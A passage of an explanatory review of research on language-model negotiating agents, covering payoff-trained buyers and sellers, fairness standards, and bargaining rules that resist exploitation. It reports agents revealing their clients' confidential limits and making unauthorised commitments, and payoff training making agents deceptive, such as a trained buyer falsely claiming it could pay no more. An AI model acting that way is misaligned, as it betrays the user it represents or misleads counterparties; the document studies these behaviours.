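That rate ranged from 2% to 80% across the models. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the company had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly $145. The agent revealed its client's limit as part of a threat, but the information was just as useful to the company as it would have been if the agent had shared it in the hope of finding a fair split.

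To measure how much a user loses when an agent reveals their limit, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the first message from each of two small models. The user's gain fell by about 30% of the most that a faithful agent could have won. This figure covers only negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without the added sentence, and in which the agent hadn't already revealed the limit on its own. It is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits a limit it has been told, while language models often fail to. Liu tested only open models, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so the strongest current systems might be less likely to reveal the limit.

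Liu also tried three safeguards on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. Instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful representation fell by 7 points. A program that blocked unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did nothing to stop the agent from revealing secrets because it checked the agent's actions and not its messages.

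## A buyer trained only on surplus

Payoff training is meant to change an agent's bargaining habits, which checklists and filters leave in place. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model negotiates thousands of times, and each update makes the moves that earned it more money more likely. The process does not reward fair splits, so if fairness sensitivity costs an agent money, training should gradually remove it.

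Training a buyer only on surplus is tempting because accommodating buyers do badly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers fastest. Despite this, it closed the fewest of the possible deals, 86%, and it also got the smallest share of the surplus, 24%. OpenAI's o3 conceded most slowly, got 47% of the surplus and still closed 98% of the possible deals. Five models are too few to prove that conceding loses deals.

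### The reward

The best evidence for payoff training comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to buy products listed on Amazon. The buyer knows its own budget and the seller knows its own cost, but neither knows the other's figure. If they agree on a price, the buyer receives

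reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

One product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, which leaves a surplus of $32.76 to divide. The buyer earns a reward of 0 for paying the whole budget, 0.5 for splitting the surplus equally (at $39.62), and 1 for buying at cost. The reward formula includes the seller's cost only to put cheap and expensive goods on the same scale. This reward corresponds to setting both α and β to zero in the inequity-aversion formula.

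A negotiation that ends without a deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation stops and the reward is −1. The formula alone would barely discourage overspending, since paying $57 for the cologne would score −0.03, almost the same as the 0 for no deal. In some negotiations the budget is below the seller's cost, and the buyer does best by quitting.

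The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and Liu and colleagues intercepted any reply that went below its cost. Without this rule, the buyer might have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes instead of bargaining well. But the rule also prevented the seller from losing money on a deal, which unregulated sellers sometimes do. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sellers sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time when no profitable deal existed.

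### What the buyer learned

Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, on 802 products. Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases:

1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer stopped opening close to its budget and began opening very low.
2. In iterations 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers often walked away, and its deal rate reached its lowest point.
3. In iterations 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals.
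4. In iterations 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it went on closing about 90% of possible deals.

They credit the last phase to persuasion. The cologne negotiation gives some idea of what that looks like. The untrained buyer offered $50, then $56, which it told the seller was its maximum, and the seller accepted. The trained buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". It then offered $25 and called that price fair, although it would have given the seller only $1.76 of the $32.76 surplus. Finally it offered $30 and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted, leaving the buyer with $26 of its budget unspent.

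So an agent trained only on surplus still talks about hardship and fairness, at least when it is asking for something. It may not have learned this from training, because the buyer's instructions include a sample reply that also cites a tight budget and offers $10. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat negotiations with the same offers and plainer messages, so low opening offers and patience might account for most of the improvement, with persuasion adding little.

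### Results against an ordinary seller

On 128 products held back from training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training and 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both closed 92% of their deals, so the difference in their rewards came entirely from price. After training, the buyer exceeded its budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from 10%.

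This is good evidence for payoff training but weaker evidence against fairness sensitivity. GPT-5.4 left more than half the surplus to the seller even though it was instructed to spend as little as possible. Either concern for the seller or poor bargaining could explain that. The untrained Qwen buyer gave away nearly all the surplus by opening near its budget and then revealing it, which is a mistake whether or not the buyer values fairness.

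Payoff training doesn't always produce a hard bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, their deal rate recovered, but they lost some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

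### Strong and hostile sellers

Liu and colleagues next tested the buyer against four sellers it wasn't trained against. One was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The other three were copies of the original seller with an added instruction to beg desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer.

The table shows roughly how each 100 units of available surplus ended up. The buyer's figure is its reward times 100, the seller's is the deal rate minus the buyer's figure, and the rest was lost in failed negotiations.

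| Seller | Trained buyer got | Its seller got | Lost | GPT-5.4 buyer got | Its seller got | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 15 | 8 | 40 | 52 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| Begging | 70 | 7 | 23 | 38 | 51 | 11 |
| Insulting | 50 | 23 | 27 | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Unyielding | 12 | 28 | 60 | 3 | 4 | 93 |

(For GPT-5.4 with the insulting and unyielding sellers, the study's main text gives lower rewards, 0.126 and −0.001, than its appendix does. The table uses the appendix, which includes margins of error.)

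The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against every seller. Its result against the strong seller, a copy of GPT-5.4, may be the best argument for payoff training. In the deals they closed with this seller, GPT-5.4 kept only about a fifth of the surplus, while the trained buyer kept slightly more than half. The trained buyer had no preference for equal splits, but its deals were more equal because it resisted a seller that would otherwise have taken most of the surplus. This resistance also lost it some deals. It closed 75%, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

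Liu and colleagues also describe the buyer as robust to hostile sellers, but the experiment doesn't show that pleading affects it less than it affects GPT-5.4. When the seller begged, the trained buyer's reward fell by about 0.07, from 0.766 to 0.695, and GPT-5.4's fell by about 0.02, from 0.402 to 0.380. GPT-5.4's drop is within the margin of error, and the difference between the two drops is also too small to be reliable. The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 with and without begging. The results also give little support to the idea that GPT-5.4 does worse out of sympathy, since it did almost as well against a begging seller as against an ordinary one.

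But begging didn't help the seller. The trained buyer reached a deal in 77% of its negotiations with begging sellers, down from 92%, and those sellers ended up with about half as much as ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues report that the buyer took 70% of the surplus in these deals, but at a 77% deal rate that would give a reward of 0.54, not the reported 0.695. If the reward and the deal rate are right, the buyer took about 91% of the surplus in completed deals, more than it took from ordinary sellers. On those figures, begging led to more failed negotiations but not to higher prices. As with feigned desperation in NegotiationArena, the effect may come from the seller's demands rather than its tone.

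Sellers did gain by being stubborn with the trained buyer. An unyielding seller got 28 from it, nearly twice as much as an ordinary seller, and an insulting one got 23. The same tactics backfired against GPT-5.4, and an unyielding seller got only 4 because GPT-5.4 nearly always left without a deal. The trained buyer still did better for its owner, getting 12 to GPT-5.4's 3. Each sale was a single deal, so refusing a stubborn seller could not get the buyer a better offer next time. But a seller that met both buyers repeatedly would learn to be stubborn with the trained one.

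### A seller trained against this buyer

The hostile sellers followed prompts and had not been trained to exploit this particular buyer. A few months later, much the same team froze the buyer after 60 iterations and trained a seller against it (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). The seller negotiated privately with three copies of the buyer, each with a different budget. It could send only seven messages in total, and its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price.

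| Seller | Share of the gap in completed deals | Deals closed | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 5% | 36% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained seller | 70% | 83% | 99.5% |

The buyer that held ordinary sellers close to their cost was therefore quite exploitable by a seller that had learned its habits. In a negotiation over a stroller caddy with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99, the seller said it could not accept less than the list price. The buyer, which had a budget of $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The buyer kept 30% of the surplus, 20 points less than an equal split. Much like the unyielding seller, this seller only had to repeat a high price and wait. It never appealed to fairness or hardship.

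Some of the 70% came from choosing the right customer, since a seller that finds the richest buyer can charge more without bargaining any better. The researchers had also fixed the buyers' opening offers at 25% to 30% of the list price, which removed one of the main tactics the buyer had learned. But the seller did as well when they lifted that restriction, raised the number of buyers to five and mixed in versions from other points in the buyer's training. It then captured 77% of the gap in completed deals, though only 71% of negotiations ended in a deal. The buyers' freely chosen opening offers also revealed something about their budgets, since the highest offer came from the buyer with the largest budget 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

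The buyer was still predictable without any reward for fairness. It had learned how to handle one kind of seller, and a second round of training exposed the weakness in that approach. The 70% is again only a lower bound.

### Profit and honesty

The trained buyer misrepresented its budget in the cologne negotiation. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether payoff training makes such behaviour more common. The agents traded cheap staples such as rice, salt and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 rated each side's honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading claims and 2 withholding information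 without misleading.

Before training, agents that knew the other side's limit were deceptive, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty in all five models tested, but they still got the smaller share of the surplus. When only the seller was informed, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the seller got 29% and the buyer got 70%. The car sellers who knew their buyers' priorities had the same problem.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, as either the buyer or the seller, with its own share of the surplus as the reward. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared each trained agent with the untrained one on identical negotiations. In the results below, the trained agent knew its counterpart's limit, but the counterpart didn't know the trained agent's limit.

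| Trained agent | Shift in price in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its own average gain | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45 points | +34 points | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46 points | +37 points | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35 points | +31 points | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47 points | +18 points | −0.72 |

The harshest agent, the CISPO seller, pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The buyer, an untrained copy of the model, went from gaining 63% of the surplus on average to losing about 3%. The CISPO seller got better prices than the GRPO seller, but its own gain rose by less because its deal rate fell by 28 points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

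Payoff training made both roles less honest, but only sellers became less trusting. Trained sellers' credulity fell by 0.26 to 0.65 points, while trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit, a result that held across about ten training runs.

The honesty ratings may partly reflect prices rather than words. In one negotiation over salt, a trained seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. It sold the salt for $6.50 to a buyer whose limit was $6.17. The judge gave the seller the lowest possible honesty score, although its opening message made no claim about its costs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the language stayed bland while the offers became more extreme. A counterpart that checked the messages for threats or lies would have noticed nothing unusual.

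In the salt negotiation, the researchers trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The resulting splits were unequal, prices moved in the seller's favour, and more negotiations failed. In one condition, the share of the available surplus that the two sides together realised fell from 90% to 83%.

### Later dealings

The surplus-trained buyer works very well for an owner who will never meet the seller again. It earns roughly twice what GPT-5.4 would against both ordinary and strong sellers. The ordinary seller's earnings fall from 52 to 15, and the strong seller's from 73 to 34. Part of the strong seller's loss benefits nobody, because the number of failed deals nearly triples.

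Owners may want more than surplus even from a single purchase. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. A score based only on profit predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose to 0.80 when the score also counted how far the buyer had brought down the asking price and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. Neither score includes the seller's gain, so the study doesn't show whether people also want their agents to treat sellers fairly.

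The seller's gain matters to a self-interested owner if it affects whether the seller comes back. Suppose a strong seller that bargains with GPT-5.4 has a 90% chance of returning after each negotiation. The two will then negotiate ten times on average, and the buyer's owner can expect to earn about 182 in total. The trained buyer earns 41 each time, so it needs about four and a half negotiations to match that, which requires a 78% chance of return. If its harder bargaining lowers the chance of return below 78%, the owner would earn more with GPT-5.4.

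A seller that does return might also remember that "I can go no higher" wasn't true and hold out longer. None of these experiments could measure either drawback, because the negotiators began each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones.

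## Agents that accept more than one standard of fairness

The surplus-trained buyer has no standard of fairness. An owner who wants a fair agent has to choose a standard, and the other agent's owner may reasonably choose a different one. If both agents hold to their standards, they can miss a deal that both owners would have welcomed.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* and built agents to overcome it. These were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. An agent that accepted several standards avoided most of the failures, but its opponent could exploit this flexibility.

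### One game with three fair outcomes

Their simplest game is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They choose at the same time. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The fair outcome depends on the welfare function, the rule that ranks outcomes for both players together. If the largest total is best, both players should play B, for a total of 5 rather than 4. If the worst-off player matters most, they should both play S, where the smaller payoff is 2 rather than 1.

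A third welfare function, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two payoffs. Suppose the players watch the same random draw and both play B with probability p, and otherwise both play S. The row player then expects 2 + 2p and the column player 2 − p, and the product is

(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

This peaks at 4.5 when p = 0.5, compared with 4 for always playing B or always playing S. So a fair coin is best by this standard, and it gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

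All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the ranking. Impartiality settles some games. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial standard would allow a fair coin flip. If they were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second outcome, so the column player couldn't cite one to demand it. Impartiality doesn't settle lopsided games like the one in the table, where each player can cite an impartial standard that favours the outcome that gives it the higher payoff.

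### How the flexible agents work

Stastny and colleagues started from a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. In training, the agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises one chosen welfare function and a punishment strategy that minimises the opponent's reward. During play, it compares the opponent's moves with the cooperative strategy and punishes the opponent for profiting by departing from that strategy.

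An agent like this can handle cheating but not disagreement about what is fair. In the game above, nobody profits from a mismatch, so the agent detects no cheating and keeps playing B while its opponent keeps playing S. In a more complicated game, the agent mistook an opponent's different standard of fairness for cheating and punished the opponent.

The flexible version has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

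1. It picks a welfare function from the set and cooperates according to that.
2. If the opponent behaves differently, it checks whether the opponent is merely following another acceptable standard.
3. If so, it picks again from the set.
4. It punishes only if the opponent is really defecting.

Suppose the agent accepts two standards, the largest total and the best result for the worst-off, and picks between them at random after each failed round. Against an opponent that only plays S, it will fail once on average before it also plays S. Two flexible agents also fail once on average, and they are equally likely to end up on B or S. Over many pairings they therefore earn about 3 and 1.5, the same as if they had used a fair coin that both could see, but without needing one.

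### Partners trained apart

Stastny and colleagues compared how agents performed in self-play, where an agent meets the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where it meets one that trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the lopsided bargaining games, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

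The same thing happened with LOLA, a learning algorithm that has no explicit welfare function. Separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs failed when paired. Owners can end up with incompatible agents even if they never chose a standard of fairness.

Accepting more than one standard of fairness largely fixed the coordination failures. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no acceptable standard, so one flexible agent in a pair was enough.

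The researchers also tried a harder game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Both players must step on some coins together to collect them, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the result of failed cooperation and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. The "equality" standard is the total reward minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

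| First agent accepts | Second accepts total only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with incompatible standards scored 0.12 with the standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The second score was probably higher because each agent held the standard that favoured its partner, so neither took anything the other objected to. Holding the partner's preferred standard wouldn't help in the simpler game, where a row player that insists on S and a column player that insists on B still get nothing.

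These scores measure whether the agents cooperated, not who gained from it. In the simpler game, (2, 2) is a perfect result when judged by how well the worst-off player does, even if the column player took advantage of the row player's willingness to accept either outcome.

### When it pays to be rigid

A column player that knows the row player is flexible does best by insisting on equality. Both players then earn 2, although the row player would prefer 4 and would expect 3 from a coin flip. The row agent can't tell whether its opponent values equality or insists on it only to earn more.

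A row player that always plays B can't be exploited in this way, because the column player's best response is also to play B, which gives the row player 4. But against a column player that never plays B, it earns 0, while the flexible agent earns 2.

So the better choice depends on who else is playing. Suppose that flexible pairs share the gains as if by a fair coin, and that a fraction q of column players are flexible while the rest insist on equality. A rigid row player earns 4q on average, and a flexible one earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. The rigid player therefore earns more when q is above two thirds. Column players who insist on equality earn 2 from each flexible row player and nothing from rigid ones, so they do better than flexible column players when more than two thirds of row players are flexible.

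If agents play both roles equally often and owners switch to whichever type earns more, the population settles at two thirds flexible agents. One pair in nine then consists of two rigid agents and gets nothing. The average payoff is 2, compared with 2.25 if everyone were flexible.

Agents can also be partly flexible. If a row agent picks the largest total 90% of the time after a failed round, it will earn about 3.8 rather than 3 once it has coordinated with an evenly flexible partner. But against a partner that insists on equality, it will fail nine times on average before it gives way, rather than once. (Another option is to go along with a self-serving standard only often enough that insisting on it doesn't pay, as some responders do with unfair offers.)

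### Choosing the standard that suits

The rigid agents in this illustration change their standard of fairness with their role, accepting only the largest total in one role and only equality in the other. People do much the same, apparently in good faith.

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes an experiment by Roth and Murnighan that closely resembles the game above. Two players had to divide 100 lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning a prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Fifty tickets each would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a split of 20 and 80 would give them $4 each. The player with the larger prize argued for equal tickets, and the other argued for equal expected winnings. Negotiations ended without agreement more often when the player with the $5 prize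 knew both prizes, because that player then had a second standard to appeal to.

In Thompson and Loewenstein's experiment, 21 pairs of business students negotiated a wage as union and management. Beforehand, each student privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral outsider would consider fair. The average was $10.61 among union negotiators and $10.46 among managers. Under the rules of the game, the 15-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. Pairs whose judgments differed more spent longer on strike. A seven-day strike, roughly the average, cost the union $595,000 and the company more than $1.4 million.

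*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews further experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and concludes that self-serving judgments of fairness are an important cause of failed negotiations. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 49 pairs of students negotiated a $100,000 claim over a traffic accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, so they had a reason not to exaggerate. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

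Half the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier experiments, because they expected only their opponent to have it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier experiment, Babcock and other colleagues varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the case, and those who learned it first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this in a computer laboratory. They count the replication as a success because they found a difference in the same direction, but it was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect.

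Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers and law students, on average, make self-serving judgments of fairness even when they represent a client. The owners of two negotiating agents would probably also choose standards that favor their own side, so the agents are less likely to have a standard in common.

### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

Stastny and colleagues prove that part of the trade-off would apply to any agents, however well designed. When a pair of agents plays the equal outcome in equilibrium, the row player earns 2 and neither agent can gain by changing strategy. No strategy can therefore earn more than 2 against that column agent, including the strategy of a row agent that wants the largest total. By the same argument, a column agent can't earn more than 1 against a row agent whose own pair plays (4, 1) in equilibrium.

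The best possible result when these two agents meet is therefore (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues state this limit for all mismatches, but the argument supports it only when each agent follows the standard that favours that agent. To do better than (2, 1), at least one agent has to become exploitable. The flexible row agent becomes exploitable, and the column player earns 2 from it instead of 1.

But the rigid agents got (0, 0), which is much worse than the limit requires. They could have reached (2, 1) by playing B together in a third of rounds, playing S together in another third, and failing in the rest. The difference between (0, 0) and (2, 1) comes from the agents' design.

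*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that can read each other's code and can sometimes avoid conflict when their usual strategies would clash. In that case, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the programs follow their usual strategies and the conflict occurs.

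DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player does worse by accepting outcomes that guarantee each player the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome. In this game, those payoffs are 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. The row player can safely offer the column player 1 as a fallback, because the column player could have got 1 by giving way. Any larger guarantee would give the column player a reason to hold out. The main assumption is that opponents won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

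A guaranteed fallback could still change how owners design their agents. In the mixed population above, a rigid row player would now earn 2 instead of 0 against a rigid opponent, for an average of 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q. This is at least as much as the flexible player's 2 + q, and the same holds for column players. If every owner chose a rigid agent for this reason, each pair would get (2, 1), a total of 3, while pairs in the mixed population without the fallback averaged 4. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it holds each player's expectations about the others fixed.

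Commercial negotiators also rarely show each other their code. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores a different way for language models to limit the damage from failed bargaining. The agent treats threats against a substitute goal as seriously as threats against what its owner values, so that an opponent can threaten the substitute instead. This too works only if the opponent believes that the agent will respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

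### Language models and competing standards

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but do worse in games like Bach or Stravinsky. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the pair failed to coordinate every other round. It could correctly predict the program's next move from the fifth round, but it began to alternate only when the researchers made it state a prediction before each choice. Its failure to alternate therefore seems to come more from not using its predictions than from holding to one standard of fairness.

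Later models vary widely in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The models in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) coordinated less well in this game when they could exchange messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more reasoning didn't raise payoffs in a related bargaining game, although the larger of two OpenAI models did better than the smaller. A high coordination rate doesn't rule out exploitation, because a pair in which one side always gives way also coordinates perfectly.

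In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One was told to follow an ethical framework, such as helping the worst-off or maximising the total benefit, while the other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The agents with a framework partly restrained the biased ones, but they didn't consistently maximise their own framework's objective, so an owner can't assume that an agent will follow a standard written into its prompt. Neither agent kept any of the resources, so the experiment doesn't measure what an opponent could gain.

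A model's standard can also change with how someone presents the choice. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to divide a set of goods. In one problem, about a third of people proposed the division that made everyone equally well off. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But when the researchers listed several possible divisions, including that one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 80% of the time. The models may just have struggled to find the equal division on their own. Even so, a counterpart may get a more egalitarian response by offering a model a list of divisions than by asking it to propose one.

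The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, had models play one of four pirates dividing treasure and examined the written reasoning of three of the models. When the models could see every pirate's share and were asked whether their own was acceptable, they tended to check whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total, or whether they envied another pirate. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they reasoned about their own payoff.

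Suppose the model values the whole treasure at $236, its own share at $73, and another pirate's share at $90. The model's share passes the first test because it exceeds $59, a quarter of the total, but the model would gain $17 by swapping. A pirate who wanted to keep the better share should ask the model whether its own share is acceptable and avoid mentioning a swap.

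## Refusing unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable

If an agent accepts several standards of fairness, opponents have a reason to claim whichever one gives them the most, but if it accepts only one, it loses deals with honest opponents who hold another. As a compromise, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that an agent may accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share.

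### Less than fair for both sides

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Agents A and B can read each other's code, so they can make binding agreements. If they cooperate in every round, they get (12, 12), which A considers fair. If they can't agree, they defect in every round and get (8, 8).

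Suppose B offers to cooperate in only three of the four rounds, on the condition that A cooperates in all four. A would get 9 and B would get 14. A would gain 1 compared with no deal, but it should refuse, because any opponent that could predict its acceptance would offer nothing better.

Now suppose B sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (B can get at most 12.67 in this game when A gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) A should refuse (11, 13) too, or opponents will profit by adjusting their ideas of fairness. But A can safely accept (10, 11), because B then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to A's standard, so B gains nothing by holding a different standard. B can accept for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B considers fair for A, and both players get more than 8.

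This differs from the usual idea of exploitability, which counts only how far the agent falls below a benchmark. At (10, 11), A is 2 below its benchmark, but Yudkowsky doesn't consider A exploited because B hasn't gained from A's loss.

### Accepting with a probability

The ultimatum game has no deals like (10, 11), because every accepted offer divides the whole amount. A responder can still produce such payoffs on average by sometimes refusing. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on the website Arbital, attributes this version of the rule to Yudkowsky as well.

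Take a pie of 10 and a responder who considers 5 fair. If she accepts an offer of s with probability p, the proposer expects p(10 − s). He can have 5 for certain by offering 5, so a lower offer doesn't pay as long as

p < 5 / (10 − s)

The table shows the results when p is just under this limit. The last column gives the human acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* reports from an experiment.

| Offer | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average | People who accept |
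|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 96% |
| 4 | 83% | just under 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | just under 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 45% |
| 2 | 62% | just under 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 56% | just under 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 | 20% |

A money-maximising proposer who knows the rule offers 5, so the responder's exploitability relative to an equal split is zero. She could get the same result by always refusing offers below 5. Refusing them only some of the time helps when the proposer sincerely disagrees about what is fair. If he thinks he deserves 6 because he did more of the work, and offers 4, certain refusal leaves both with nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, they lose an average of 1.67 between them. This loss grows with the disagreement, reaching 3.75 if he thinks he deserves 8.

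Other rules also make an equal split the proposer's best offer, but they waste more through refusals. In a discussion of Samin's *How to Give in to Threats* (2024), a reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. A responder following this rule would accept an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time and refuse half of all equal splits.

### Armstrong's version without a penalty

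Stuart Armstrong, who also works on decision theory, replied to Yudkowsky with a less wasteful version, in which each player gets the share the other considers fair for them. In the four-round game, A would get 11 and B would get 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). If the proposer considers 6–4 fair and the responder considers 5–5 fair, the proposer gets 5 and the responder gets 4, so they lose only 1 of the 10.

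The drawback is that the proposer's claim now affects only the responder's payoff. The proposer gets 5 whether he claims 6 or 9, but the responder's payoff falls from 4 to 1. A proposer who cares only about his own money has no reason to prefer either claim. One commenter described "pirates", agents that settle such ties by choosing whatever is worse for the other side, and noted that even a tiny penalty would deter them. A proposer could also threaten to make the extreme claim, since carrying out the threat would cost him nothing.

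The same commenter thought that the penalty could shrink towards zero as agents became better at reading each other's decision rules. Commercial negotiators can rarely do that, so a small penalty seems worthwhile. Some waste may be unavoidable anyway, because according to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both always be efficient and give agents no incentive to lie about what they want.

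### Nonexploited bargaining

Scott Garrabrant generalised Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players in *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017). Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes where that player doesn't feel exploited, though the set may include outcomes where the player exploits others. The procedure keeps the outcomes that are in every player's fair set, then picks one where no player could do better under another remaining outcome without some other player doing worse.

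The fair sets must overlap for this to work. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that puts the outcome in its own fair set. These responses also must not jump as the others' actions change. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that everyone considers fair.

In his main example, two players cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. If each player objects only to cooperating more than the other, the outcomes neither objects to are those where p = q. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

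Suppose instead that each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 1.1 and 0.8. For each unit that a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each player u, where

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u)

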